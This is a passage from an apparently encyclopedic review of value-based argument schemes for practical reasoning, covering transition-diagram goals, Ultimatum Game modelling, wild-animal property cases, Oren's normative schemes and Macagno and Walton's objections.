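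The treatment of goals needed a separate repair. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim (2016), in *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams*, call the goals of the 2007 version very inexpressive. In the wording above, an action achieves a goal only if the goal was false before and true afterwards. A vaccination programme that keeps a disease out of a country would achieve nothing, because the disease is absent both before and after. The repair distinguishes four kinds of goal:

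- to achieve something desirable that is absent
- to remedy something undesirable that is present
- to maintain something desirable that would otherwise end
- to avoid something undesirable that would otherwise happen

Three small logic programs accompany the model. One defines goals in terms of the basic propositions, another specifies which goals promote or demote which values, and the third computes the effects of joint actions. If an opponent denies that a goal promotes a value, an agent can cite the rule linking the two, and they can argue about that rule. Agents can therefore dispute much of what the 2007 version did not let them argue about when choosing an action.

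By this stage the five lines of AS1 had become a tree of schemes, a transition diagram and three programs. In 2016 the authors still described the result as semi-formal. They planned to restate it in ASPIC+, a general framework for structured arguments, and to rework their old examples in law, medicine and public consultation to see how much the revisions improved on the original.

### Predicting what other people will do

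Atkinson and Bench-Capon used the Ultimatum Game to study how an agent can allow for other people's choices. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The 2020 survey cites an analysis of 37 papers in which the average offer was 40 per cent of the sum, and another study in which about half of responders rejected offers below 30 per cent. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive offer, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible.

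In their model, the players value each other's money and contentment as well as their own, and they may also value equality and generosity. A responder insulted by a low offer will reject it if they rank their own contentment above their own money. A proposer who expects this has a selfish reason to offer more.

In 2018, Atkinson and Bench-Capon compared the model with a study of 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent. They gave cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life different rankings of the values, and the resulting offers and rejections closely matched those observed. The match is weaker evidence that the model can predict behaviour than it seems, because the study that supplied the data had already used cooperation and trade to explain the differences. But it shows that rankings of a few values can reproduce behaviour that self-interest alone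 does not explain.

### Legal cases

*Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley, treats legal reasoning as a kind of practical reasoning because, when precedent does not settle a case, the judge is also choosing what the law should be for later cases. The paper models a group of property cases about wild animals, including *Pierson v Post*, a dispute over a hunted fox that the thesis also analyses.

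In *Young v Hitchens* (1844), a fisherman had almost closed his net around some fish when a rival went in through the gap and caught them. The fisherman lost his case because he had never possessed the fish, and the court held that deciding what counts as unfair competition was not its job. In the model, the argument that the competition was unfair promotes economic activity, and the reply about the court's role promotes judicial restraint. An audience that prefers economic activity to judicial restraint can resist the reply and decide for the fisherman. The same facts can therefore lead to different decisions in different places and periods.

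The thesis and the papers leading up to it contributed only part of this, the scheme for generating arguments and connecting them to values. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner had already proposed in 1993 that courts should choose between competing precedents by asking which decision better serves the purposes of the law, and Bench-Capon had modelled the animal cases as a graph of arguments in 2002.

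ANGELIC, a later method by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon for encoding case law, draws even less on the thesis. It breaks a legal question down into a hierarchy of issues and factors, an approach taken from CATO, Vincent Aleven's program for arguing with precedents. According to Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, no system based on models of legal argument was in everyday use as of 2017. They blamed the legal profession's conservatism, its hourly billing, and the amount of common-sense knowledge a realistic system would need.

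More recent legal work has continued to develop the role of values. Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon (2024) point out that a judge's values can determine which arguments the judge can construct, as well as which ones the judge accepts. This is a problem for any account in which two parties first agree on a set of arguments and then rank them differently. In 2025 Wyner combined value-based reasoning with ASPIC+, the framework Atkinson and her colleagues had chosen for their own scheme in 2016. Both papers build on the wider study of values in argument, to which the thesis contributed.

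### Norms, and Walton's objections

In *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, Oren credits Atkinson's scheme as an inspiration, but his basic scheme is an argument that the agents should carry out a whole sequence of joint actions. Arguments for different sequences attack each other, since only one sequence can happen. Oren uses preferences between sequences in the role that Atkinson gives to values, and further schemes give reasons for those preferences, such as that a sequence achieves a goal or avoids breaking an obligation.

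In Oren's example, an employee can go to work or visit her sick mother, and her boss can fire her or keep her on. The boss is obliged not to fire her, but is also permitted to if she misses work. If she cares more about her mother than her job, the method's result is that she should visit her mother and will keep her job. Oren calls this result odd and traces it to a gap in the model, which left out the boss's preference for firing her over keeping her on if the work went undone. Once he adds that preference, she loses her job if she visits her mother.

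Oren chose not to use value-based frameworks because they need one consistent ranking, and he wanted to detect inconsistent preferences. His own approach requires all the agents to agree on a sequence, and the number of arguments can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

Walton himself made the most direct criticism. In *Practical Reasoning Arguments*, Macagno and Walton (2018) welcome the inclusion of values but object that the scheme is a list of statements with no premise connecting them to the conclusion. In particular, it does not specify how a goal promotes a value, or how that bears on whether to act. They also complain that its sixteen critical questions have no clear order of priority.

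Earlier work by Atkinson and Bench-Capon answers some of this. The formal version in the thesis states how the action leads to the new state, the state to the goal and the goal to the value, but it records the last link without explaining it. The rules connecting goals to values, added in 2014, can supply that explanation. The three stages of 2007 put the questions in a rough order, but seven questions fall into the final stage in no specified order.

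Macagno and Walton propose replacing the single scheme with six, arranged in three levels. An argument for an action rests on an evaluation of its consequences, which rests on how the speaker classifies the situation. Their example is the dispute between Vladimir Putin and Barack Obama over Syria in 2015. Putin argued for cooperating with Bashar al-Assad as a force for stability. In their analysis, he counts the suppression of opponents and terrorists as "stability" and leaves out the repression that Obama blamed for the conflict. The two presidents disagree first about how to classify Assad's rule, and then about how much stability matters.

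An AATS can express part of that dispute. Obama could deny that supporting Assad promotes stability and, with the later additions, could attack the rule linking the two. But if the model's builders included no proposition about repression, he would have to get one added before he could make his argument, and the schemes for choosing an action do not help with that.
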